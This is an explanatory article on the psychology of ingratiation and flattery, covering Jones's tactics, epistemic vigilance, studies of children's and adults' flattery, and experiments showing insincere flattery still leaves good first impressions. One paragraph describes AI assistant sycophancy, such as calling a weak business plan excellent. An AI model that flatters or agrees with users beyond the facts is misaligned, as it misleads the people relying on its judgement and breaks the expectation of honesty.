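# Flattery and agreement from sources with no apparent stake

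## What is ingratiation, and how do people check a source's motives?

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make a particular person like the one who performs it, usually in order to influence that person. The social psychologist Edward E. Jones coined the term. In a 1964 book, he defined it as a class of "strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in their view of how attractive one's own qualities are. The word "illicitly" limits the definition to behaviour whose purpose the ingratiator does not disclose, since most friendly behaviour makes people more likeable. Researchers call the recipient the target and anyone who watches an observer.

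Jones described four tactics. Flattery, which researchers also call other-enhancement, is praise meant to please its recipient, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a junior employee might tell her manager that his talk was the best of the conference. Opinion conformity is agreement meant to please, whatever one's own view. A man on a first date might hear that his companion can't stand jazz and say that he dislikes it too. The other two tactics are doing favours and describing oneself in whatever way one thinks the target will like. Later researchers added modesty, jokes, name-dropping and acting helpless. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* includes ordinary habits such as smiling and asking questions.

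Such a list is not enough to identify ingratiation, because whether an act is ingratiating depends on its motive. In Vonk's example, helping a friend study for an exam is just helpful unless the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car. A hope like that is an ulterior motive, which is an unstated reason for praising or agreeing that has nothing to do with whether the statement is true. Jones sorted ingratiation by what the ingratiator wants, which may be a reward, protection from some harm, or the target's respect and approval. Some ingratiation is carefully planned. Vonk describes enslaved Black people who voiced agreement with white authority figures to get lighter duties, hoping that their overseers would eventually watch them less closely and they could escape. But she also thinks that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, which is a little hard to reconcile with Jones's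 "strategic" and "designed". A flatterer who has no conscious plan can sincerely deny having one.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

An employee whose promotion rests with one manager has every reason to flatter her, and everyone in the office knows it. Psychologists call this the ingratiator's dilemma: the more someone depends on the target, the more reason they have to flatter and the more suspicious the flattery looks. Vonk makes the same point from the observer's side. Onlookers easily spot a subordinate flattering a superior, because the subordinate's dependence alerts them to a possible ulterior motive. (The superior, who is enjoying the praise, tends to be slower.)

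*Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of corporate directors and board appointments, describes the dilemma in terms of status rather than dependence: the high-status people most worth influencing are also the hardest to ingratiate oneself with. Status and dependence usually go together, since people mostly want things from those with more power than themselves, but not always. A tourist who compliments a famous actor on the street is flattering someone of very high status but doesn't depend on the actor for anything. If dependence causes the suspicion, the tourist's compliment should arouse less of it than an employee's compliment to a boss.

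Some of the techniques Jones describes seem to be ways around the dilemma, because they use a little candour to make the rest look sincere. A flatterer can first concede faults that the target already admits to, then praise a quality the target is unsure of. Someone who means to agree can begin by disagreeing about something minor and save the agreement for a matter on which the target badly wants support.

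A listener can judge a source's motives only from what they can see. The source's apparent stake is what the listener thinks it would gain from being believed or liked, and this may be larger or smaller than its actual stake. For example, the employee may have honestly admired the talk, and the tourist may be hoping to sell a screenplay.

### Epistemic vigilance

Suspicion of flatterers is one case of what Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, call by that name: the set of mental checks people use to decide whether to believe what they are told. They start from the premise that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and so does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. The truth often works, and it is easier to keep straight than a lie. But people's interests seldom coincide exactly,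 and sometimes a false statement serves the speaker better. Flattery is close to a pure case of speaking for effect, because the flatterer wants to be liked, and the accuracy of the compliment matters only to the extent that the target might notice it is wrong.

Given that risk, people would gain little from listening to each other unless they could adjust their trust reasonably well. Sperber and colleagues infer that people can do this, at least well enough to benefit from communication on average. They compare the process to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because each of them monitors the others' paths. This monitoring is usually too slight to notice, but it increases when someone starts to lurch.

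The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards, if at all. In one of their experiments, participants learning Hopi vocabulary read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them during the signal. As Gilbert's team predicted, distracted participants later remembered false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues argue in reply that participants had no reason to spend effort on these sentences, because learning that a Monishna is not a star had no implications for them. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with sentences whose falsehood would mean something to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

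That reply seems right about Monishnas, but it makes flattery more puzzling. Vonk reports that people who are flattered are typically less suspicious than those who watch it happen. If vigilance rises with relevance, people should check compliments carefully, because few statements matter more to them than an assessment of themselves. Their wish to believe the compliment may be enough to explain the difference.

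People can check a source as well as the content of what it says. In the account given by Sperber and colleagues, a reliable source must be competent, meaning that it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share that information with this audience. Their example is Joan, who can generally be trusted on Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell, even though her knowledge is the same. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who are competent and benevolent, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

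But adjusting trust to every topic, audience and occasion takes effort, and people often fall back on a general impression, which they form quickly. Willis and Todorov showed participants photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person was. The answers correlated at 0.73 with those people gave when they had unlimited time. Demeanour doesn't help much in catching lies either. People do badly at it even with training, and even when the liars are three years old. But a listener can often see the situation, such as Joan holding a print with a price on it. That is probably why the apparent stake counts for so much in everyday judgments of honesty. Sperber and colleagues, however, were sketching a field of research more than reporting settled results, and they wrote that the way people fit their trust to the situation most needed study.

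### Three questions about motive

A source is "benevolent" in this sense, which is narrower than kindness, only if it says what it regards as true. Sperber and colleagues allow that a source may fail this condition through indifference as well as malevolence. They treat it as a single condition, but a listener checking it can ask at least three different questions: does the source gain if I believe it, is it trying to influence me, and would it have said this even if the claim were false?

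People tend not to distinguish these three, which does no harm in Joan's case because all three lead to the same conclusion. But suppose a man has finished his first novel and wants to know whether it is ready for publishers. His neighbour says it is. She isn't trying to influence him and gains nothing if he believes her, but she says much the same about everything people show her. A literary agent also tells him the book is ready, and offers to represent him. The agent gains if he believes her and signs, and she is certainly trying to influence him. But she earns her commission only if a publisher buys the book, so she would be unlikely to say the same about a bad one.

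The neighbour passes the questions about gain and influence and the agent fails them, even though the agent's opinion is good evidence about the novel and the neighbour's is worthless. The man's writing teacher might be a harder case. If she praises the book to keep him writing, she is trying to influence him but gains nothing herself, and she too might have praised it regardless of its quality.

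Only the last question bears directly on whether to believe the praise. The questions about gain and influence give clues to its answer, and people presumably use them because a stake is often easy to see. To find out what the neighbour would have said about a bad novel, the man would have to know what she has said about other people's bad novels, and he has only heard her talk about his own book. The last question also covers competence as well as benevolence. The neighbour may love everything she reads, in which case she is a poor judge of novels. He can't tell whether she does, but he doesn't need to know that to decide whether to believe her praise.

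### Praise with no particular gain in view

The neighbour's behaviour is common and starts early in life. In a study described in University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head*, Kang Lee of the University of Toronto and Genyue Fu of Zhejiang Normal University asked children aged three to six to rate drawings. Some of the drawings were by children and adults the child knew, and others were by strangers. Each child rated the drawings both with the artist in the room and with the artist away, and a higher rating in the artist's presence would count as flattery.

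The three-year-olds gave the same ratings regardless of who had made the drawing or who was listening. Half of the four-year-olds flattered the artist. The five- and six-year-olds gave higher ratings when the artist was present, even if the artist was a stranger, but they raised their ratings more for people they knew.

A five-year-old who overpraises a stranger's drawing has no particular gain in view, but Lee leans towards a self-interested explanation. He suggests that adults flatter either out of gratitude or as an investment in someone who may be useful later. He says that "we don't know which the child is doing", but the flattery of strangers looks to him like small investments. A follow-up experiment gives him some support. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) reports that Fu and Lee found that six-year-olds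 raised their ratings more for people they were likely to deal with again than for people they might never see again, which suggests that the prospect of a later gain influenced them.

Chevallier and colleagues ran a similar task with 36 boys aged 12 to 15, half of them autistic. Each boy rated a set of drawings on a seven-point scale. A second experimenter then came in, asked him to rate two of them again, and told him that one was her own. The 18 non-autistic boys raised their ratings of her drawing by one point on average, and none lowered them. Their average rating of the other drawing did not change. The autistic boys' average ratings hardly changed for either drawing. Across both groups, boys who took more pleasure in social situations flattered more (a correlation of about 0.5), while pleasure in other things did not predict flattery. The groups were small, and the difference between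 them only just reached statistical significance. The experimenter was also about to give each boy more tasks, so her goodwill may have been worth something to him. Still, the results fit the view, which Chevallier and colleagues take from Jones and his co-author Wortman, that flattery mostly comes from a spontaneous desire to be liked and is only rarely planned.

Nina Truscott, a reader, pointed out in a letter to the University of Toronto Magazine that both of Lee's reasons are selfish, and that the child might just not want to hurt the artist's feelings. Later experiments suggest that this is at least part of the reason in older children. In *Children tell white lies to make others feel better* (2015), children aged seven and above were more likely to lie about a woman's artwork when she had said she was sad about it than when she seemed indifferent. Five-year-olds showed only a trend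 in that direction. *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* found that children told more white lies when the recipient was present. Older children, however, were more willing to tell the truth when it served the recipient's long-term goals, especially if the recipient was absent.

A benevolence check is little help in judging this sort of praise. The child wishes the artist well and wants nothing from her, so anyone who checked his motives for signs of exploitation would find none, but that wouldn't show that the drawing is good.

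AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts warrant, for example by calling a weak business plan excellent. An assistant has no promotion or favor to gain from the user, and any interest its maker has in pleasing customers does not show in the conversation. Do people trust praise and agreement more when the source seems to have nothing to gain, even if they suspect it would have agreed with them anyway? If so, does an assistant's agreement pass the checks that would catch a human flatterer?

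## How well does flattery work, and who sees through it?

Psychologists have studied ingratiation in both laboratories and workplaces. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined 69 of these studies in a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect across studies. He found that ingratiation slightly improved people's ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. So an employee who praises her manager's talk can expect him to like her more, but she can expect only a slightly better performance review.

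### How large is the effect?

Gordon's averages vary a good deal by tactic. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum essay for people who want to earn more to give more away, lists them as follows.

| Tactic | Average effect (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.31 |
| Opinion conformity | 0.23 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 |
| Several tactics, or whichever the ingratiator chose | 0.10 |
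| Doing favours | 0.05 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the average ratings of two groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary within a group). Suppose half of a large group of managers hear a compliment from an employee and the other half don't. With a d of 0.31, the average manager who heard the compliment would rate the employee higher than about 62% of the managers who didn't. If compliments had no effect, the figure would be 50%. So flattery makes a real difference, but it would be hard to notice in any single office.

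These figures are a layman's reading of Gordon's tables, and they give one number per tactic without separating liking from performance. They also don't show how widely the effects vary within self-presentation. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for poor performance 0.59, both well above flattery, while self-promotion had an effect of -0.17. People who talk themselves up seem to do slightly worse than people who don't try to ingratiate themselves at all.

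According to the essay, flattery worked better than the other broad tactics on superiors, equals and subordinates. Its lead was largest with superiors, while opinion conformity came close to it with equals. The large lead with superiors is a little surprising, because the ingratiator's dilemma should make a boss the hardest person to flatter. But the suspicion may come mostly from other people in the office rather than from the boss, who decides promotions.

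Laboratory studies found much larger effects than field studies did, and the essay gives the average effect in the field as negative. One reader suggested that ingratiation might work only on strangers, and that colleagues who deal with each other for years catch on. The essay's author replied that the setting no longer made a significant difference once Gordon allowed for how obvious the ingratiation was.

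In 2003, Higgins, Judge and Ferris reviewed 23 studies of how people at work get what they want and reached a more favourable estimate. Ingratiation correlated with success at 0.33 in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies, or roughly 0.70 and 0.43 as Cohen's d. Even the field estimate is larger than Gordon's average for flattery. Some of the gap may come from what they counted as success, which often combined interview ratings, performance ratings and career outcomes.

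Field results are also hard to interpret, because researchers don't assign employees to flatter their bosses. An employee whose boss already likes her probably finds it easier to be charming, which would make ingratiation look more effective than it is. An employee who is struggling has more reason to flatter, which would make ingratiation look useless or even harmful. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems, but they mostly study strangers with nothing at stake. The evidence supports a small to moderate benefit on average, but I would not rely heavily on any particular figure for real workplaces.

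Higgins and colleagues also compared ingratiation with other ways of influencing people. Only rational argument did as well, with a correlation of 0.26 against 0.23 for ingratiation overall. Openly offering to do something in exchange had a correlation of -0.03, not significantly different from zero. Part of the reason may be that proposing a trade discloses what the employee wants and ingratiation does not, although the two tactics differ in many other ways.

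### Liking, believing and complying

In Aesop's fable, a fox praises a crow who is holding a piece of cheese in her beak. The crow believes the praise and caws to prove that she has a voice, which makes her drop the cheese. But people can also like a flatterer without believing the praise, or do what the flatterer wants without much liking them.

Most of the evidence in Gordon's review concerns how people judge the flatterer, so it doesn't show whether they believed the compliment. Some evidence suggests that flatterers gain credibility. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, cite several studies of selling, two of them by John Seiter, in which customers were more likely to trust and comply with a salesperson who complimented them. But a customer who is told she has excellent taste may trust the salesperson's advice on shoes a little more and still doubt the compliment.

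Flattery also affects behaviour well beyond shops. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, review research in which flatterers were more likely to be hired and to be appointed to corporate boards. Board seats are a useful example because they are valuable and the people who fill them have plenty of experience with flattery.

Rogers and colleagues describe several reasons why a leader might reward a flatterer, some of which don't require the leader to believe the flattery. People who receive a compliment often feel that they owe something in return. Refusing a request is uncomfortable and risks looking uncaring, which may especially worry high-status people because others tend to expect them to be cold. A leader who grants a favour also enjoys the flatterer's gratitude at once, while any resentment among the rest of the staff is uncertain and comes later. A manager could therefore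 know that an employee was flattering him and still find it easier to say yes, though he would be readier to comply if he believed the compliment.

### What observers notice

People who watch flattery tend to dislike it. In Radboud University's *How the ego inhibits personal development and social attachment*, Vonk says people find it "extremely irritating" to see someone curry favour with the boss, but it "works like a charm". Kim (2019), in a dissertation on employees and their supervisors, calls ingratiation a double-edged sword because it helps employees build a good relationship with the supervisor but often makes everyone else think less of them.

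The dislike isn't automatic, though. Vonk (1999), in *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, asked 129 people to judge 20 actions. Participants gave likeable actions more moderate ratings when they were directed at a superior rather than a subordinate, presumably because they saw more than one possible reason for being kind to a boss.

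This discounting turns into contempt when observers also learn that the flatterer treats subordinates badly. Vonk (1998) reports five experiments in *The slime effect* on how people judge someone who is pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. Participants found such a person extremely dislikeable and "slimy". In the third experiment, pleasant behaviour towards a superior made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates then confirmed the suspicion.

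Looking at how someone treats subordinates is quite a sensible way to check their motives for praising a boss. Subordinates usually have less to offer, so this is a rough guide to how the person behaves when they have little to gain. If a colleague praises everybody's talks, his praise of the boss's talk probably wasn't a bid for promotion, though it may still be worthless as a guide to the talk. If he praises only the boss and sneers at the interns, an observer has good reason to think that the boss's power explains the praise.

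Observers also seem to do this without much effort. In Vonk's fifth experiment, participants spontaneously picked out the pattern of "licking upward-kicking downward" no matter how much time they had to process the information. Ham and Vonk (2011) went further in *Impressions of impression management*, arguing that people can infer an ulterior motive as spontaneously as any other trait. Their participants read sentences such as one about John, who volunteers to help paint his boss's house. John could be helpful or ingratiating. Asking people whether John is ingratiating would put the idea into their heads, so Ham and Vonk tested for the inference indirectly, with a relearning task. If readers have already connected a person with a trait, they should find it easier to learn that pairing later.

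But quick suspicion can also be wrong. In Vonk's fourth experiment, participants mistakenly perceived the person as more likeable towards superiors than towards others. This was an illusory correlation, meaning that the information they were given did not contain that connection. They apparently inferred it from their idea of how a slimy person behaves. An observer with that habit will catch more flatterers than a trusting observer, but will also accuse more people who were just being nice.

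Observers may also disapprove of flattery out of envy. *Observing flattery* (Chan and Sengupta, 2013) examined how people react when they hear someone else receive a compliment that seems sincere. Such a compliment should arouse little suspicion, and observers could regard the flatterer favourably on reflection. Across four experiments, however, Chan and Sengupta found evidence that observers' more spontaneous reactions were negative. They attribute this to the envy observers feel when they compare themselves unfavourably with the person being praised. That envy can benefit the flatterer. For example, a shopper who overhears an assistant admiring another customer's coat might resent them both and then buy an expensive coat herself.

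Envy makes it harder to tell whether observers see through flattery as well as people usually assume. A colleague who hears someone praise the manager may dislike the flatterer because she has spotted an ulterior motive, because she wishes the praise were for her, or both, so her dislike alone doesn't show that she has seen through the flattery.

In their first experiment, Cavazza and Guidetti found that a compliment had no detectable effect on suspicion, either among the people it praised or among observers. They had 63 Italian university students read part of a speech by a fictitious candidate for student representative. In one version, he told students of the reader's own department that he had always valued them. In another, he said the same to philosophy students, and none of the participants studied philosophy. A control version left out the compliment. Students liked the candidate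 most when he praised their own department, slightly less when he praised the philosophy students, and least when he praised nobody, but only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant.

Students from different departments still belong to the same larger group, so Cavazza and Guidetti repeated the experiment with a political candidate who praised either university students or farmers. They recruited 175 students and excluded 41 who couldn't recall which audience the candidate had addressed. This time the compliment improved opinions of him among both the people he praised and the observers, and again suspicion did not explain the result. They suggest that listeners transfer the attitude back to the speaker, so someone who says kind things about farmers seems kind.

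The students read the candidate's compliment without apparent alarm, even though he had an obvious stake in winning their votes. The compliment was only one polite sentence in an imaginary speech, and perhaps people expect politicians to compliment their audiences and regard it as good manners. It probably also helps that no one at the meeting loses anything when the candidate says he values farmers, whereas in an office with one promotion to give, every colleague who wants it has a reason to mind another's flattery.

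### What observers think of the target

When a manager promotes someone who praised his talk, his staff may judge him for it. In seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that observers often thought a leader who did favours for a flatterer had naively "fallen for flattery". The damage came from rewarding the flatterer. Leaders can hardly prevent people from flattering them, and a leader who does nothing in response to a compliment gives observers much less reason to think him naive.

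Rogers and colleagues explain the inference as a kind of projection. Observers find the flattery transparent and assume that any competent leader would too. If the leader rewards it anyway, they conclude that he didn't see through it. Rogers and colleagues point out that this could be unfair to a leader who did see through it but had another reason to grant the favour. In their last study, they looked at how the leader's apparent awareness of the flatterer's motives changes the damage to his reputation.

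Rewarding flattery consistently made leaders look less competent. It also affected how committed participants felt to the leader and how fair they thought the organisation was. These reactions make sense, because if compliments can win a favour once, they can presumably do so again, and colleagues who don't flatter may expect to lose out.

The results for warmth were less clear, because granting a favour looks generous to the recipient but unfair to everyone else. Leaders could seem warmer to observers who didn't know them, but familiar leaders did not. This fits earlier experiments on newcomers. People who imagined they were new to a job rated a supervisor as warmer after watching a subordinate ingratiate himself with her, even when the experimenters had told them she was unpleasant and ineffective. The effect disappeared among people who imagined they were contractors about to leave.

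A newcomer has to get along with the supervisor for some time and so has good reason to hope that she is nice, while the departing contractor doesn't care. This motive is a guess, since newcomers may also just lack information and use whatever they can find. If it is right, observers, too, can be lenient about flattery when they want the impression it gives to be true.

### Why do targets suspect less?

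Targets of flattery have that kind of reason almost by definition, since the pleasant picture is of themselves. Gordon found that the effect of ingratiation depended on whether the person judging was the target or an observer. *Ingratiation* describes one way to compare the two, in which some participants meet an actor who ingratiates himself with them and others watch the same episode with somebody else as the target. Since everyone sees the same behaviour, a difference in their judgements should come from being the target. Similarly, in job interviews, attempts to make a good impression raise an applicant's ratings more when the interviewer does the rating than when an onlooker does.

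In her 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, Vonk explains this by people's desire to think well of themselves, which psychologists call the self-enhancement motive. A compliment satisfies that desire only if it is sincere, so the target has a reason to take it as sincere that an observer lacks. On this account, the manager is able to spot a flatterer and would do so at once if the employee were praising another manager.

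There are at least three rival explanations. One is that targets are too busy to be suspicious. The manager has to smile, think of a reply and avoid looking vain, while his colleague at the next table only has to listen. But experiments by Vonk and by Ham and Vonk suggest that suspicion often takes little thought, which weakens this explanation. Cavazza and Guidetti's first experiment also gives it little support. Students who read a compliment remembered the rest of the speech better than students who read none, and they listed about as many thoughts about it. Reading a speech at one's own pace is much easier than holding a conversation, though, so inattention could still matter in live encounters.

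Flattery may also work through reciprocity. People tend to like those who like them, and this could happen without any wish to think well of themselves. Cavazza and Guidetti favour this explanation for their own results, because the compliment raised students' opinion of the candidate without making them examine his speech more closely or suspect him less. Reciprocity explains liking well, but it does less to explain why a target would believe the compliment or overlook the motive behind it, since people can like a flatterer back and still notice the exaggeration.

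The remaining rival explanation is that the compliment sounds true to the person receiving it. Most people have a fairly high opinion of themselves, and Rogers and colleagues mention this as a reason why targets often fail to scrutinise flatterers. If the manager already thinks he gave an excellent talk, the employee's praise seems correct to him, and people seldom wonder about the motives of someone who tells them what they already believe. His colleague thought the talk was average, so she needs some other explanation for the praise, and the employee's ambition is the obvious one.

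Targets may believe flattery because it matches their existing view of themselves, or because they would like it to be true, which is self-enhancement. The two explanations are easy to confuse because both start from the target's good opinion of himself, but they have different implications for a manager who thinks his talk went badly. Under the first, he should be as suspicious of a compliment on it as anyone. Under the second, he should welcome the compliment, perhaps more than a confident speaker would. Jones's technique of praising a quality that the target is unsure of makes most sense if targets' wishes affect what they believe. Both explanations probably apply in most cases, since people have to find a compliment plausible before they can enjoy believing it.

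### When neither side looks closely

The flatterer has little reason to look closely either. In *Ingratiation*, Vonk describes what Jones called the "autistic conspiracy", where "autistic" has its old sense of thinking guided more by wishes than by facts. The flatterer wants something and the target wants to feel appreciated. Both get what they want as long as neither examines the exchange, and both leave thinking they get along very well. The employee may end up convinced that she admired the talk, and a sincere manner presumably makes her more persuasive the next time.

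This arrangement helps explain why flattery can last in an office where everyone else complains about it, because the two people best placed to stop it enjoy it. Vonk adds that ingratiation makes ordinary life smoother, as when people keep quiet about a colleague's terrible new haircut. Someone who questioned every kind remark would be tiring to be around and would probably receive fewer of them.

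A good reply to all this is that praise is often deserved. Rogers and colleagues themselves note that people can compliment others purely out of kindness. If a manager gave an excellent talk and an employee tells him so, he isn't mistaken to believe it, and he may know more about the talk than the colleague who rolls her eyes. The difference between targets and observers shows that something other than the quality of the talk influences at least one of them, but it doesn't show which. Observers can also be wrong, for example because they are envious or in the habit of seeing insincerity where there is none.

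To show that targets of flattery are biased, researchers would need cases where the quality of the work is known. If managers believed praise for their good talks but doubted the same praise for their bad ones, they would be judging fairly well, however cynical their staff were. If they believed it equally in both cases, the self-enhancement explanation would look much stronger, even though the managers would be right about their good talks.

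## Does flattery work on people who recognise it?

People are often slow to suspect a flatterer, but sometimes the motive is obvious, as when a shop praises its customers' taste to sell them things. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied this kind of flattery in their 2010 paper *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, and argue that it leaves a good impression even on people who consciously dismiss it. Popular articles have since presented the paper as proof that seeing through flattery is no protection, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

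### The leaflet from the department store

In an experiment by Chan and Sengupta at HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense, then rated the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds to answer each question, while the rest had no time limit. The hurried group rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively (HKUST, 2010).

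Chan and Sengupta treated the hurried ratings as a measure of implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions, and the unhurried ratings as a measure of explicit attitudes, which people have had time to think over. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly classed the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive. So the most likely reason for the gap is that people with time to think rated the store lower because of its motive. But people in a hurry might rate any store more kindly, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the compliments raised anyone's opinion.

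In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight after reading, 54% picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta had predicted that more people would pick the flattering store after a delay, because they expected people to find their considered judgement harder to recall by then and to rely on their first reaction instead.

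The 54% is just as informative as the 80% that most retellings emphasise. If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, about half of the participants would have chosen each one without any flattery. On that assumption, the compliments barely helped the store among people who chose at once. Recognising the motive roughly cancelled the benefit but didn't turn them against the store.

The groups were probably small. *The Business of Emotion*, an article in HKUST's research magazine, mentions 55 students in a study with a three-day delay. If these were the students who chose coupons, and about half of them chose immediately, the difference between 54% and 80% is roughly seven people, which would only just be statistically significant.

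A third study tested whether the good impression would survive criticism. After the flattery, participants read about the store's faults, such as a narrow range of clothes and high prices. The criticism lowered their explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones. If the same happens with real shops, a customer could agree with a friend that a shop is overpriced and still feel drawn to it when she walks past.

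Chan and Sengupta also tested whether the good feeling comes from self-enhancement. If it does, people who already feel good about themselves should respond less to flattery. Before showing the leaflet, they asked some participants to write about a trait they valued in themselves and others to write about one they wanted to change. According to Scientific American, self-affirmation weakened the effect of flattery on implicit attitudes and self-criticism strengthened it. This fits the self-enhancement explanation and makes it less likely that haste alone produced the good feeling, because a short writing task would then probably not have changed it.

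The summaries overstate this result a little. HKUST describes the self-affirming participants as unaffected by flattery, but its evidence is that they rated the store lower than participants who hadn't done the writing task. This shows that flattery affected them less, not that it had no effect. *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* (Medical Economics, 2010), an article for doctors, infers that insincere flattery works especially well on people who don't feel good about themselves. This may be true, but Chan and Sengupta changed only what people had been thinking about a few minutes earlier. Someone with chronically low self-esteem might react quite differently, for example by being unable to believe the compliment.

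### One attitude or two?

Suppose a shopper enjoys the leaflet for a moment, then reflects that the store prints it for everybody. On the dual-attitudes account, which Chan and Sengupta favour, she keeps her warm first evaluation of the store alongside a cooler second one, and the situation determines which guides her.

According to Petty, Briñol and DeMarree (2007), in *The Meta–Cognitive Model (MCM) of Attitudes*, theorists of dual attitudes usually assume that people store implicit and explicit attitudes separately, forming the first through association and the second through reasoning. They also assume that each guides behaviour in different situations. The shopper's cool explicit attitude should guide her when she sits down to decide where to buy a winter coat, and her warm implicit one when she grabs a coupon on the way out of the door. On this account, criticism of the flattering store's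 prices changed only her explicit attitude, and the store did better after three days because that attitude had become harder to retrieve.

The main rival account assumes that the shopper has only one stored attitude toward the store, a warm one. She reports it unchanged when she has to answer quickly, but with more time she adjusts it for anything else that comes to mind, including the store's motive. *The MODE model* (Fazio and Olson, 2013) describes the best-known theory of this type, in which people correct a first reaction only if they have both the motivation and the opportunity. A five-second limit removes much of the opportunity.

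This simpler account can also explain the other results. After three days the shopper may remember that she rather liked the store but not why, or she may not bother to work out its motive again for the sake of a coupon. The first possibility resembles the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive as people forget where it came from. The result on criticism fits as well, because a person also needs time to consider high prices.

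The comparison between hurried and unhurried ratings gives little support to either account, because different people gave them. Chan and Sengupta inferred from the behaviour of separate groups that one person holds both a warm and a cool attitude, but they did not observe anyone holding both at the same moment.

On both accounts, the warm reaction survives the correction, which is what matters most to a flatterer. They differ on whether the cool judgement survives too. If the shopper has stored it, a small reminder might bring it back; otherwise, she will have to notice the flattery again each time the store comes up. Researchers could test this by having people return after three days and reminding half of them, just before they choose, that the store had wanted to sell them something. If that reminder brought the figure back down to about 54%, the 80% would look more like forgetting than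 like a separate attitude that resists correction.

Petty and colleagues propose a third account that borrows from both. They suggest that people can tag an evaluation as true or false and store the tag with it. The shopper's memory would then hold something like "good store" tagged as "false". If the tag is weak, she may recall the evaluation without it, and people tend to presume that an untagged evaluation is true. Petty and colleagues base this last claim partly on Gilbert's research on belief, which includes the Hopi vocabulary experiment.

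Timing should matter a good deal on this account. Petty and colleagues point out that people who hear "John is not clean" can turn it into "John is messy", but are less likely to do this if they hear "John is clean" and only afterwards learn that it is false. So a shopper who suspects the store before she reads the compliment should correct for it better than one who enjoys it first. Petty and colleagues also think that retrieving the label could become automatic with practice, so a person with long experience of salespeople might rate the store lower even in five seconds.

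Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), in *Easier Done Than Undone*, give some independent reason to think that first reactions linger. In four experiments on imagined social groups, people readily formed automatic preferences for one group over another, but these preferences were harder to reverse than to create. The parallel with flattery is imperfect because the imagined groups didn't compliment the participants, and because a reader may recognise a store's motive from the first line of its leaflet, before forming a preference.

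All three accounts are also compatible with the five-second rating being a quick judgement that participants were aware of making. Petty and colleagues note that psychologists use "implicit" sometimes for quick reactions and sometimes for attitudes of which people are unaware. HKUST describes the implicit attitude as lying outside awareness, but a time limit shows only that an answer was quick. A participant who gives a store a high rating knows that she has done so, and five seconds is long enough to recognise an attempt at flattery. Common measures of automatic attitudes, such as the Implicit Association Test, don't involve asking people for their opinion. Olson and Fazio (2009) discuss what researchers may infer from gaps between implicit and explicit measures, which is a reasonable concern here. The leaflet experiments support a claim about first impressions much better than a claim about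 unconscious ones.

### A flatterer who needs a favour

People who write about flattery often cite an older experiment alongside the leaflet. In 1978, Drachman, deCarufel and Insko studied how much men liked someone who had evaluated them. In the popular version, the men most liked the person who flattered them without restraint, even if the comments were untrue. Some accounts add that the flatterer needed a favour and the men knew it, and treat the experiment as proof that people like a flatterer whose motive they have spotted.

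These versions mean different things. A man can know that he is bad with money and still think that the person praising his thrift means it. He can also believe a compliment is accurate while knowing that the person paying it wants a favour. An account that covers only untrue comments leaves out the part about motives.

The version with the favour is weaker evidence than it seems, because "liked most" compares the flatterer with people who praised the men less. Suspicion could halve the benefit of his praise and he would still be liked most. The result shows that someone who needs a favour does better to praise than to criticise, which few people would dispute. Measuring how much his need reduced the men's liking for him would require a comparison with an evaluator who praised them equally but needed nothing.

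There is also some evidence against the idea that praise needn't be true. In *Interpersonal attraction as a function of the accuracy of personal evaluations* (1969), four people secretly working with the experimenter evaluated each participant. Their evaluations covered every combination of favourable or unfavourable and accurate or inaccurate. Participants preferred favourable evaluators to unfavourable ones, and accurate evaluators to inaccurate ones. The two experiments are compatible if people like someone who praises them falsely more than an honest critic, but less than someone who praises them accurately. A flatterer would then do best to praise something the target is actually good at.

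### How much does "works" mean?

Chan and Sengupta write in their abstract that a favourable first reaction to flattery persists alongside a judgement that discounts it, and that the first reaction has more influential consequences. The American Marketing Association, which publishes the journal, reprints the abstract in *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, but precedes it with advice to flatter customers both in person and in promotional materials, including customers the company hardly knows. The abstract doesn't describe any test of flattery in person, where a clumsy compliment may annoy someone enough to make her leave.

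Other retellings omit the evidence that people discounted the flattery. Medical Economics explains that people discount flattery when they recognise its motive, but it reports only the hurried ratings and the ones from a few days later, so a reader could easily conclude that thinking it over made no difference. HKUST's magazine writes that flattered people were more likely to "actually purchase" from the store, but the store was fictional. Scientific American is more exact and reports that implicit attitudes better predicted how likely people said they were to buy something and to join the store's club. People could state those intentions without spending any money.

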